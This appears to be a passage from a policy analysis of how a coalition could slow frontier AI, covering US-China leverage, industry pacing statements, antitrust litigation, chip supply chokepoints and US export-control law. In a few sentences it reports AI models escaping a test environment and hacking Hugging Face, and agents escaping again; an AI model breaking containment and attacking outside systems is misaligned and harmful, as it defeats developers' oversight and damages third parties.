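
People who oppose going first often argue, as arms negotiators do, that a state that gives up its weapons before a treaty has nothing left to trade. In their view, China might agree to joint limits because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. If the United States stopped on its own, China's position would improve every month and it would have less reason to sign.

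Others think trust is scarcer than leverage. alesziegler, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that competition between the United States and China is the main obstacle to a pause, and that Washington should therefore ease its chip controls to help make one possible. In the discussion that followed, alesziegler argued that America already has plenty of leverage because of its global power, but that China has little reason to trust American intentions.

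Some evidence of the distrust comes from Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), which reports Chinese experts' view that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who don't are both trying to contain China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and took the story from China's *Global Times*, so the article is poor evidence of what Chinese officials privately believe, though better evidence of what the Chinese public hears. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering", but Leicht and Singer think this probably reflects the present rivalry and that Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

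The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Easing chip controls would give up leverage, so the objection about disarming early fully applies. Limiting the coalition's own training would leave those controls in place. The coalition could adopt mandatory tests, or even a slower pace, and still have its chips to bargain with. It would lose only the leverage that comes from having better models. Tests would reduce that leverage very little, but a long halt could eliminate it.

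Limits at home would also answer the complaint that Washington demands restraint it won't accept itself, but they would not be enough, because Beijing needs to know what it would get in return. The United States imposed its main chip controls in 2022 without offering to lift them if China regulated AI. alesziegler prefers proposing common rules first and imposing controls only if China refuses, much as Western governments tied sanctions on Russia to its war in Ukraine. It is too late to follow that order exactly, but Washington could still state its terms for lifting the existing controls.

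Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose combining a slowdown at home with an offer of mutual inspection. Chinese inspectors would work inside American AI companies and American inspectors inside Chinese ones, with access to internal messages, code and records of how each company used its chips. China could then check American restraint for itself, but it would also learn most of what American companies know. Choussat and Khoja think this loss would be small because spies and departing employees already leak so much. They expect China to have a strong incentive to accept if AI has caused severe instability, for instance through mass unemployment or new weapons in the hands of terrorists, so their argument gives less reason to expect agreement now.

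### If followers slow down with the leader

All of these costs would shrink if Kokotajlo is right that Chinese developers mostly piggyback on American progress. The essay *America First* points out that some people who say this also warn that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down. If the piggybacking claim is largely true, that warning is doubtful, and the United States might be able to slow AI development worldwide without a treaty.

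The author suggests that American companies could delay releasing new capabilities while continuing their internal work. Chinese developers would then have less to copy, and America would keep its lead. America would give up little through this form of restraint, but it would do little about the danger of losing control of a model inside the company. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Nolan, one of them was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

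If American companies slowed their research as well, that danger would also fall, but a follower could still close the existing gap. Greenblatt and his co-author think that slowing down early could have almost no downside if American developers are bad at stopping leaks, Chinese progress comes mainly from the leaked models and algorithms, and the American developers all slow down together. A faster pace would then add little to their lead, because the results would soon reach China anyway.

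"America First" calls the argument speculation and says it needs a measurement of how much of each new foreign model's ability comes from the public abilities of American ones. The essay offers only some social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It also acknowledges that Chinese companies invented several techniques that American companies now use.

Even a good measurement of how much Chinese developers copy would not fully show how much they depend on copying. Copying is cheaper than original research, so a company may do a lot of it and still be able to manage without it. Predicting what would happen after an American slowdown also requires knowing how fast Chinese developers improve where there is little to copy, for example in areas where American companies keep their best results private. Until someone shows that they are much slower there,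 the coalition would be unwise to count on followers stopping when it does.

### Whether the United States would go first

American support for restraint falls as it gets stricter. Several states have passed laws that require safety policies or tests. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three of these laws called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot".

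Support for being able to slow AI development has grown within the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, especially in case AI systems begin to design their successors faster than people can follow. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Choussat and Khoja report that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the message.

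The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask any company to do so yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The signatories also said that competition prevented any one company from slowing down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off cooperating but each fears losing out if the others don't.

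On 12 September, Amodei went further and called for the industry to slow down now. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree not to compete, and that subscribers would get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

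Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Leicht and Singer mention the further risk that the president might use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. The antitrust lawsuit is an obstacle to a private agreement, but the coalition plan relies on public law. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

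A company can also stop on its own without breaking antitrust law. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face incident, and Fortune reported in late September that it was pausing a second time because its agents had escaped again. These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop in response to an accident, at least briefly. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would stay stopped while its rivals continued.

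In November, Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation and describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles, which include risk assessments, outside audits, independent evaluators working inside the companies, and a speed limit to prevent AI systems from taking over all the work of improving AI.

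Such a law would need the support of President Trump, who has mostly resisted the idea. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he said in September that "whoever wins AI wins". In the same remarks he conceded that "we can put guardrails", but complained that "negative forces" were warning about things that would not happen. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation.

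Trump's tone later softened somewhat. Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026) that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). Safety rules that barely slow development might meet the condition he gave Reuters. A halt clearly would not, and a slower pace probably would not either unless China joined.

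His administration has nevertheless restrained American developers when it saw a threat to security. It brought about the weeks-long suspension of Anthropic's models and the delay to GPT-5.6. Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency, which limits their value to a coalition. Allies could not easily copy them, and China could not check that the United States was applying them to itself.

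## Where control over AI chips lies

The coalition can bring outsiders under its limits only by withholding something they can't get elsewhere. *Pax Silica*, a study of American chip diplomacy by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where a single region controls over 65% of the world market. Following one AI chip from design to data centre shows which of these points matter most.

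### From design to data centre

Engineers first lay out the chip's billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do its arithmetic. Their design software comes mostly from two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and from Germany's Siemens. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to If Anyone Builds It, and Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the others outside China. None of these four chip designers has its own chip factory, so they send their designs to a foundry.

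The foundry builds the chip in dozens of layers on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon. For each layer, it coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating. Other machines then remove or add material according to the pattern. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, using optics from Germany's Zeiss. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, probably no other company could make those optics. Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned analysis, estimates that Japanese firms have more than 90% of the photoresist market, though its figures are only a rough guide.

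Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all AI chips. It took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung was second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026). These figures include simple chips as well as advanced ones. *If Anyone Builds It* puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at about 90%, and says that most AI chips use a family of processes that probably only two or three plants support.

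The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to feed it data fast enough. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, earned 50% and 33% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and America's Micron earned 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so their combined share has stayed around 80%.

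TSMC usually does the next step too, mounting the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. This form of packaging is called CoWoS. Server makers then add power supplies, cooling and network connections, and ship the finished machines to data centres.

| Step | Main firms | Market share | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens (Germany) | Most of the market | Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean, mainly for simpler chips |
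| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US) | Nvidia alone has the vast majority of AI chips | Huawei (China) |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | None; older DUV machines can do part of the work |
| Optics for EUV machines | Zeiss (Germany) | Sole supplier | None |
| Immersion DUV machines, the most capable DUV type | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon (Japan) | ASML has over 60% of all DUV machines, by closelooknet's estimate | Nikon; early Chinese models |
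| Photoresist | JSR, Shin-Etsu, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan) | Japan has over 90% | DuPont (US) |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco (Japan); Siltronic (Germany) | Japanese firms lead | Other established wafer makers |
| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of the most advanced processors | Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) for less advanced chips |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18% | CXMT (China), which has 10% of the wider market for working memory |
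| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan) | About 75%, by closelooknet's estimate | Amkor (US); JCET (China) |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta (Taiwan); Dell, Supermicro (US) | Spread over many firms | Many, including Chinese firms |

Controls disrupt other industries least when they target production steps used almost only for AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading American designers used only about 11% of the most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, while phones, PCs and other products used the rest. The same four companies now use 80–85% of CoWoS packaging, and in late 2025 they used nearly all the HBM. These figures are uncertain because Epoch AI infers them from company revenue and assumptions about each chip, but the difference between 11% and 80% is too large to be an artefact of the method. The coalition could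 therefore restrict HBM and advanced packaging with little effect on phone production.

### Why EUV machines are hard to copy

The finest detail a lithography machine can print depends mainly on the wavelength of its light. Engineers use the formula

half-pitch = *k*₁ × λ / NA

where the half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next, λ is the wavelength, and NA measures the range of angles over which the optics gather light. The factor *k*₁ depends on how well the factory runs the process, and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and have an NA of 1.35. Standard EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33. For the same *k*₁, an EUV machine can therefore print details about three and a half times finer.

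Air and glass absorb light of such a short wavelength, so the machine has to operate in a vacuum and use extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. It produces the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. The machine is the size of a school bus and weighs 200 tons. According to If Anyone Builds It, even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain for advanced chips.

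A single EUV machine would be of limited help to anyone trying to copy it. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues report in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (2026) that the US Commerce Department told ASML in June that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. Liu writes in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (2026) that the rumour was ridiculed. Even if it were true, China would still lack the suppliers of thousands of parts and the experience of making those parts work together.

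Some of that experience comes from machines already in use. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, writes that ASML improves its machines with operating data that even the factories running them can't see. The engineer adds that Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's but still can't get them into advanced factories. If so, a rival needs both a machine that works and customers willing to rebuild their production around it.

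### Doing without EUV

A factory without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by patterning the same layer several times. SemiAnalysis gives the example of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, whose finest wires repeat every 28 nanometres. ("5-nanometre" names the generation and isn't a measurement of the chip.) By the formula above, a single DUV exposure cannot print lines that repeat more closely than about every 72 nanometres, so a factory using DUV would have to pattern this layer several times.

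The factory can instead print lines 112 nanometres apart, coat both sides of each one, and remove the original lines. This leaves two thin lines for every line it printed. Repeating the process leaves four, spaced 28 nanometres apart. The initial exposure needs a *k*₁ of about 0.39, well above the limit. Further exposures cut the lines to the required shapes. SemiAnalysis reports that both TSMC and SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation this way. It thinks 5-nanometre chips are possible too, at a higher cost than with EUV but one a state could afford.

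The extra steps also lower the yield, which is the share of chips on each wafer that work. Each step can introduce a defect, and successive patterns must line up to within a few nanometres. If thirty extra steps each ruined 1% of the otherwise working chips, only about 74% of them would survive. PauseAI describes SMIC's production as plagued by low yields.

The extra exposures also take up machine time, which Tom's Hardware points out is scarce with a small fleet of scanners. A factory that needed three times as many exposures per wafer and got half the yield would make only a sixth as many working chips from the same scanners. So withholding EUV machines does more to reduce the number of good chips an outsider can make than to prevent it from making them at all. That still helps the coalition, since frontier training takes so many chips.

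### New chips and chips already in place

How quickly a cut-off takes effect depends on what the coalition withholds. If it stops selling finished AI chips, imports end immediately. If it stops selling HBM to an outsider with its own chip factories, those factories can continue until they use up their stockpiles. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, shortly before new American controls closed that market. At eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for about 875,000 chips. A ban on new lithography machines takes even longer to have an effect, because it mainly limits factories that have not been built yet.

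None of these measures disables the chips an outsider already has. *If Anyone Builds It* says that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a chip factory can keep producing them for much longer. Its draft treaty therefore presumes approval for sales of chips between members, but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. A country that joined, built its own supply chain and then left would be a more lasting problem than one that left with a stock of chips.

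Suppose the coalition has ten times as many AI chips as an outsider and doubles its stock every year. If it cuts off the outsider completely, it will have forty times as many after two years. But if it also stops adding chips as part of its own restraint, its advantage will stay at ten to one. The outsider also gets more out of its existing chips as algorithms improve. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, cites research finding that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, after sixteen months the same chips could train a model that would have needed four times as many at the start.

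Cutting off an outsider's chip supply can give the coalition years of extra time if it happens before the outsider has enough chips to train a dangerous model. After that, the coalition needs the outsider's cooperation to limit how it uses the chips it has.

### The hold that comes with servicing

A supplier of lithography machines keeps more influence after the sale than a supplier of AI chips does. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, says that installed chipmaking tools need regular calibration, replacement parts, software updates and visits from engineers. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML earned €2.8 billion of its €9.3 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026 from servicing and upgrades.

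China operates an estimated 350 immersion scanners, according to @lithos_graphein. ASML's installed machines produce every advanced chip that China currently makes, Tom's Hardware reported. Another Tom's Hardware article described rules under which ASML could provide basic maintenance but not upgrades that would significantly improve performance. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go much further. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on both selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

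TrendForce thinks a servicing ban might have a more lasting effect than a ban on new machines, because other companies would struggle to replace ASML's precision parts and software. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, disagrees. *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026) quotes him as guaranteeing that if ASML left its Chinese customers' factories, someone else would immediately start servicing the machines under another brand. He said this had already happened with other companies' tools, and that the factories using them were still running. Fouquet has a commercial interest in avoiding a ban, but Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories already use third-party engineers and grey-market parts on older machines.

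@lithos_graphein raises the more serious objection that a Chinese toolmaker could take over the abandoned scanners, study them part by part and collect their operating data. The ban would then help China develop the machines the coalition was trying to keep from it.

Both sides could be partly right. Without ASML's support, most scanners might keep running but gradually lose the precision that repeated patterning requires. This would hurt production of advanced chips first and affect simpler chips less. Nobody has shown how long this would take. The coalition could also fully carry out its threat to withdraw support only once, because a Chinese repair industry would then grow up.

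Fouquet also pointed out that ASML knows the condition of its machines because it services them. A coalition that withdrew service would lose this information about the machines in Chinese factories. It might gain more by offering to keep servicing factories that accepted monitoring of their output, although Beijing would have to agree.

### Which states can close a step

A state that hosts the only supplier of an essential input can stop production for everyone. Taiwan could halt most of the world's supply of new AI chips within months by closing TSMC's plants. The Netherlands could stop deliveries of EUV machines, but existing factories would keep producing chips. Germany could also stop those deliveries by withholding Zeiss's optics, although it isn't among the five states whose participation Belfield considers essential.

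A coalition can cut off an outsider only if every state with a suitable supplier refuses to sell to it. South Korea could withhold more than 80% of HBM by itself, but the United States would also have to stop Micron from selling. The Netherlands would need Japan's help to block sales of immersion DUV machines, because Nikon also makes them. The United States can do a lot alone by restricting chip designs and design software, but this would hurt a country that buys Nvidia chips much more than one that designs its own.

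Any supplier that stays out of the coalition can keep a step partly open. The Netherlands, for example, has continued to allow servicing that the United States restricts (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). Cutting an outsider off from all of these steps would take at least the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, preferably with Germany. The existing alliances don't quite match this list. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, nine countries formed Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on chip supply, in December 2025. Taiwan is only a guest, and Germany is represented only through the European Union, which is also a guest.

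Suppliers lose less by refusing Chinese orders while they have more customers than they can serve. Epoch AI says that all three HBM makers have effectively sold out and expects the shortage to last through 2027. In October, Shilov (2026) reported in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that ASML's customers were already trying to secure machines for 2030. But China still provided a third of ASML's sales in 2025, and that business will be harder to give up once demand elsewhere weakens.

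China can also block some steps in chip production. It refines almost 90% of the world's rare earth metals, and the Elcano Royal Institute expects other countries to remain partly dependent on it for at least a decade. This dependence already affects lithography. Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier* describes a German coatings firm that faced shutdown without Chinese rare earths. A coalition that tightened its controls would have to expect China to use this leverage, and stockpiles or new refineries would take time to build.

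### If Taiwan is blockaded or attacked

Most new AI chips pass through Taiwan, so a blockade or attack there could deprive the coalition of both its own supply and the power to withhold chips from others. A blockade would keep finished chips from leaving the island. It would also threaten production, since Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and TSMC relies on foreign chemicals and parts. An attack could destroy the plants, and replacing them would take years.

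Samsung, Intel and TSMC's factories in the United States could make some of the missing processors. But adapting a chip design to another company's process and testing it can take a year or more. The processors would also need advanced packaging, and Taiwan does most of that too.

Chips already in data centres would keep working, so the coalition would not immediately lose its advantage in compute. But China would probably lose less of its new supply than the coalition would. Export controls already keep many of TSMC's best AI chips from Chinese buyers, and SMIC's factories on the mainland could keep making chips as long as they had parts and materials. China's own production would matter more the longer the interruption lasted.

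China probably couldn't solve its chip shortage by capturing TSMC's plants intact. According to PauseAI, ASML's EUV machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. Even if some machines still ran, they would need Dutch servicing and Japanese materials.

The coalition's chip strategy may affect the risk of war. If China could buy TSMC's best chips, it would lose that access by attacking or blockading Taiwan. The more completely the coalition withholds the chips, the less access China has to lose, although a war would still do enormous damage to its trade. Offering access in return for limits on AI would give Beijing another reason not to attack or blockade Taiwan.

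## How export law and allied consent create control

A company that dominates a step in chip production gives the coalition leverage only if some government can order it to refuse a customer. Every government has this power over firms on its own territory. The United States also claims it over foreign factories that use American tools, so it can control chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan even if they never enter the United States.

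### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS summarises in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS can regulate exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It can issue these rules without announcing them in advance or inviting comments.

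Most controls require the seller to apply for a licence, and BIS judges the application by a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial" it will nearly always refuse, while under "case-by-case review" it might grant the licence.

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their speed. It multiplies the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers in those operations to get the chip's total processing performance, or TPP. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the main threshold of 4,800. The newer H100 scores about 15,800. Some slower chips that pack a lot of performance into each square millimetre also need a licence, because a buyer could otherwise wire several together to match a faster one.

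The Entity List restricts customers instead of products. Once BIS lists a company, sellers need a licence to supply it with goods that others can buy freely. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has been on the list since 2019.

Thresholds and lists would achieve little if a foreign factory were free to make the chip for a foreign customer. The foreign direct product rule therefore applies US export law to a foreign-made item if American technology or software went directly into producing it, or if the factory's essential equipment is a product of American technology.

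Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and asks TSMC to make it. TSMC's plants use American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of each chip, so the foreign direct product rule applies even if the chip contains no American parts. The chip's TPP is 6,400, well above the threshold. TSMC therefore needs a licence to send the finished chips to China, which BIS would normally refuse. If the designer is on the Entity List, TSMC may need a licence even for a much slower chip.

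The rule would still apply if the chips were sent to a third country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest changes by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that BIS has kept the rule's worldwide reach for advanced chips.

The designer might instead lie about what the chip can do. Since January 2025, a foundry has had to presume that any processor from its advanced production lines is a controlled data-centre chip. It can overcome the presumption if BIS trusts the designer, or if a suitable manufacturer or packaging firm vouches that the chip has too few transistors to be one. BIS introduced this rule a few months after researchers found that Huawei's AI chips contained TSMC-made processors ordered by another Chinese company, Sophgo. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS narrowed the ways of overcoming the presumption in November 2026, depending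 on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered.

TSMC obeys the rule because breaking it would be ruinous. BIS can fine a company twice the value of an illegal sale, prosecutors can seek prison terms, and Washington could cut off the American parts and software that its plants need. A factory that ran without American technology would therefore have little reason to comply.

Export law covers transfers to foreign countries and foreign people. It can affect who uses an American company's model, but it cannot limit what the company trains in an American data centre. Coalition states would need separate legislation to restrain their own AI development.

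### From one threshold to a list of countries

The United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. They covered chips with both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and very fast connections to other chips. They also covered chipmaking equipment, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections, and sold them in China legally. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and added the one for performance per square millimetre. Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was about half the main threshold, which made it weak for training, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good for running finished models. In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and added about 140 companies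 to the Entity List. So for two years the controls blocked some sales but left gaps, and each revision targeted products that the previous one had allowed.

In its last full week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including every state that Belfield considers essential to a chip agreement, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy virtually none. Most countries fell in between, each limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027.

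A country in the middle tier had several ways to get more chips. According to the White House's summary at the time, a government could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security. A company that met strict security standards could apply for its own allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the national limit. The rule also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, which O'Keefe had wanted a coalition to protect.

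This was the closest any government has come to writing membership terms for a chip coalition. But the terms were meant to keep chips and models away from China. No country had to test its AI models or supervise its developers, and the United States accepted no limit on its own training. A country with no AI safety law could belong to the top tier. Still, the rule showed that BIS could attach conditions to large chip purchases, count the chips, and give better terms to governments that cooperated. Adding an AI safety condition would have depended more on political will than on new legal mechanisms.

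The sorting caused trouble, partly because it put ten European Union members in the top tier and the other seventeen in the middle. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that industry and American allies had protested, and that it remained unclear which parts were still valid until BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026.

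The rule that replaced it also treats countries differently. Besides restricting overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose these countries because it thinks chips may reach China through them, not because of how they regulate AI. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the aims as protecting national security and promoting American technology around the world.

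### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant the licences after all. In August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue.

In December 2025, Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, if the government received 25%. BIS then changed its policy on licences for such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this policy still stood in December 2026, although Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 under these licences.

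The Entity List has been just as changeable. In September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. That would have stopped a listed firm from buying through a subsidiary. Six weeks later, BIS suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths. BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

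These reversals weaken the coalition's offer to outsiders, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Let *p* be the probability, as an outsider sees it, that it will stay cut off if it refuses the coalition's limits. Let *q* be the probability that it will keep receiving chips if it accepts them. Accepting then raises its chance of having chips from 1 − *p* to *q*, a gain of

*q* − (1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 1.

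If both probabilities are 90%, accepting the limits raises the outsider's chance of having chips by 80 percentage points. If both are 60%, the gain is only 20 points. At 50% there is no gain, so an outsider would have no reason to accept any limits for the sake of chips, however badly it wanted them.

The H200 decision lowered *p*, because China gained permission to buy better chips without accepting any limit on AI. The licence requirements for Singapore and the other four countries lowered *q*, because they showed that a friendly country can lose easy access at short notice. Both effects would be less serious if Washington had tied its changes to how the countries regulated AI. Instead, China learned that it could get chips by bargaining over trade, and the revenue share gave the US government a financial reason to keep selling.

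A coalition can't promise never to change its controls, because an outsider that accepted limits would need the controls relaxed in return. The H200 decision at least shows Beijing that Washington isn't determined to withhold good chips forever. A safety agreement needs a published condition for relaxing the controls and some assurance that nobody will relax them for any other reason. BIS can close a loophole overnight, but a president can use the same power to reopen it, so BIS is poorly placed to give that assurance.

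### What the other chip states control

American controls would be much weaker without allied ones, but the allies do not all restrict the same things.

| State | Its own controls | Main gap compared with American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | No EUV machines for China; licences for immersion DUV machines since 2023, with older models added in 2024 | Allows some servicing that the United States restricts |
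| Japan | Licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, with easier terms for friendly countries | No general ban on citizens helping advanced Chinese factories |
| South Korea | Mostly the standard international list of sensitive goods | Limits on selling HBM to China come mainly from American law |
| Taiwan | Licences for sensitive technology; Huawei and SMIC on its own restricted list since June 2025 | Limits on making AI chips for other Chinese companies come mainly from American law |

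The Netherlands and Japan set their own export controls, although both acted after heavy American lobbying. In December 2024, Washington rewarded them by exempting them and about thirty other countries from most of a new foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. South Korea and Taiwan received no exemption.

The coalition's control over HBM and over TSMC's production therefore depends on a single government. If Washington decided to allow such exports, South Korean and Taiwanese law would probably not stop most of them. Dutch and Japanese controls would remain in force unless those governments changed them too. South Korea also has a special reason to avoid confronting either the United States or China, because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China and need American permission to bring in new equipment. The United States used to give them standing permission,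 but from 2026 it required them to seek approval each year.

None of these countries makes chip exports depend on how the buyer regulates AI. Belfield's certificate would therefore require every chip-producing state, including the United States, to change its law.

### Three bills before Congress

Congress is considering three bills that would make some of these controls harder to reverse and extend others to allies. None had become law by 8 December 2026.

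The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Faisal writes that it would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would deal with smuggling by requiring location checks or inspections for exported AI chips. Rehman (2026) writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

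The MATCH Act is the bill that matters most to allies. It would give them 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, and if they didn't, the United States would restrict their companies itself. Faisal reports that negotiators have softened the servicing provision, so ASML could keep servicing restricted machines in China with American permission.

Supporters want to attach the bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Jim Banks got the OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing objected to the plan for all three bills, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the bills for the first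 time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). Faisal describes this as the last approval supporters needed.

Within days, the MATCH Act's passage looked less certain. Senator Ruben Gallego called it too broad and said Congress might have to postpone it until next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Gallego still expected enough support for restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China, so the other two bills probably have a better chance.

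The OVERWATCH Act would raise *p*, because a president could no longer approve sales of the best chips during a trade negotiation. But 18 months is short for a state deciding whether to build its own chip industry. The ban would also run for a fixed minimum period, whatever China did about AI safety. And if Congress can block individual licences, an outsider that had earned access could lose it through a congressional vote as well as a president's decision, so the bill would make exclusion steadier without making the offer of access more reliable.

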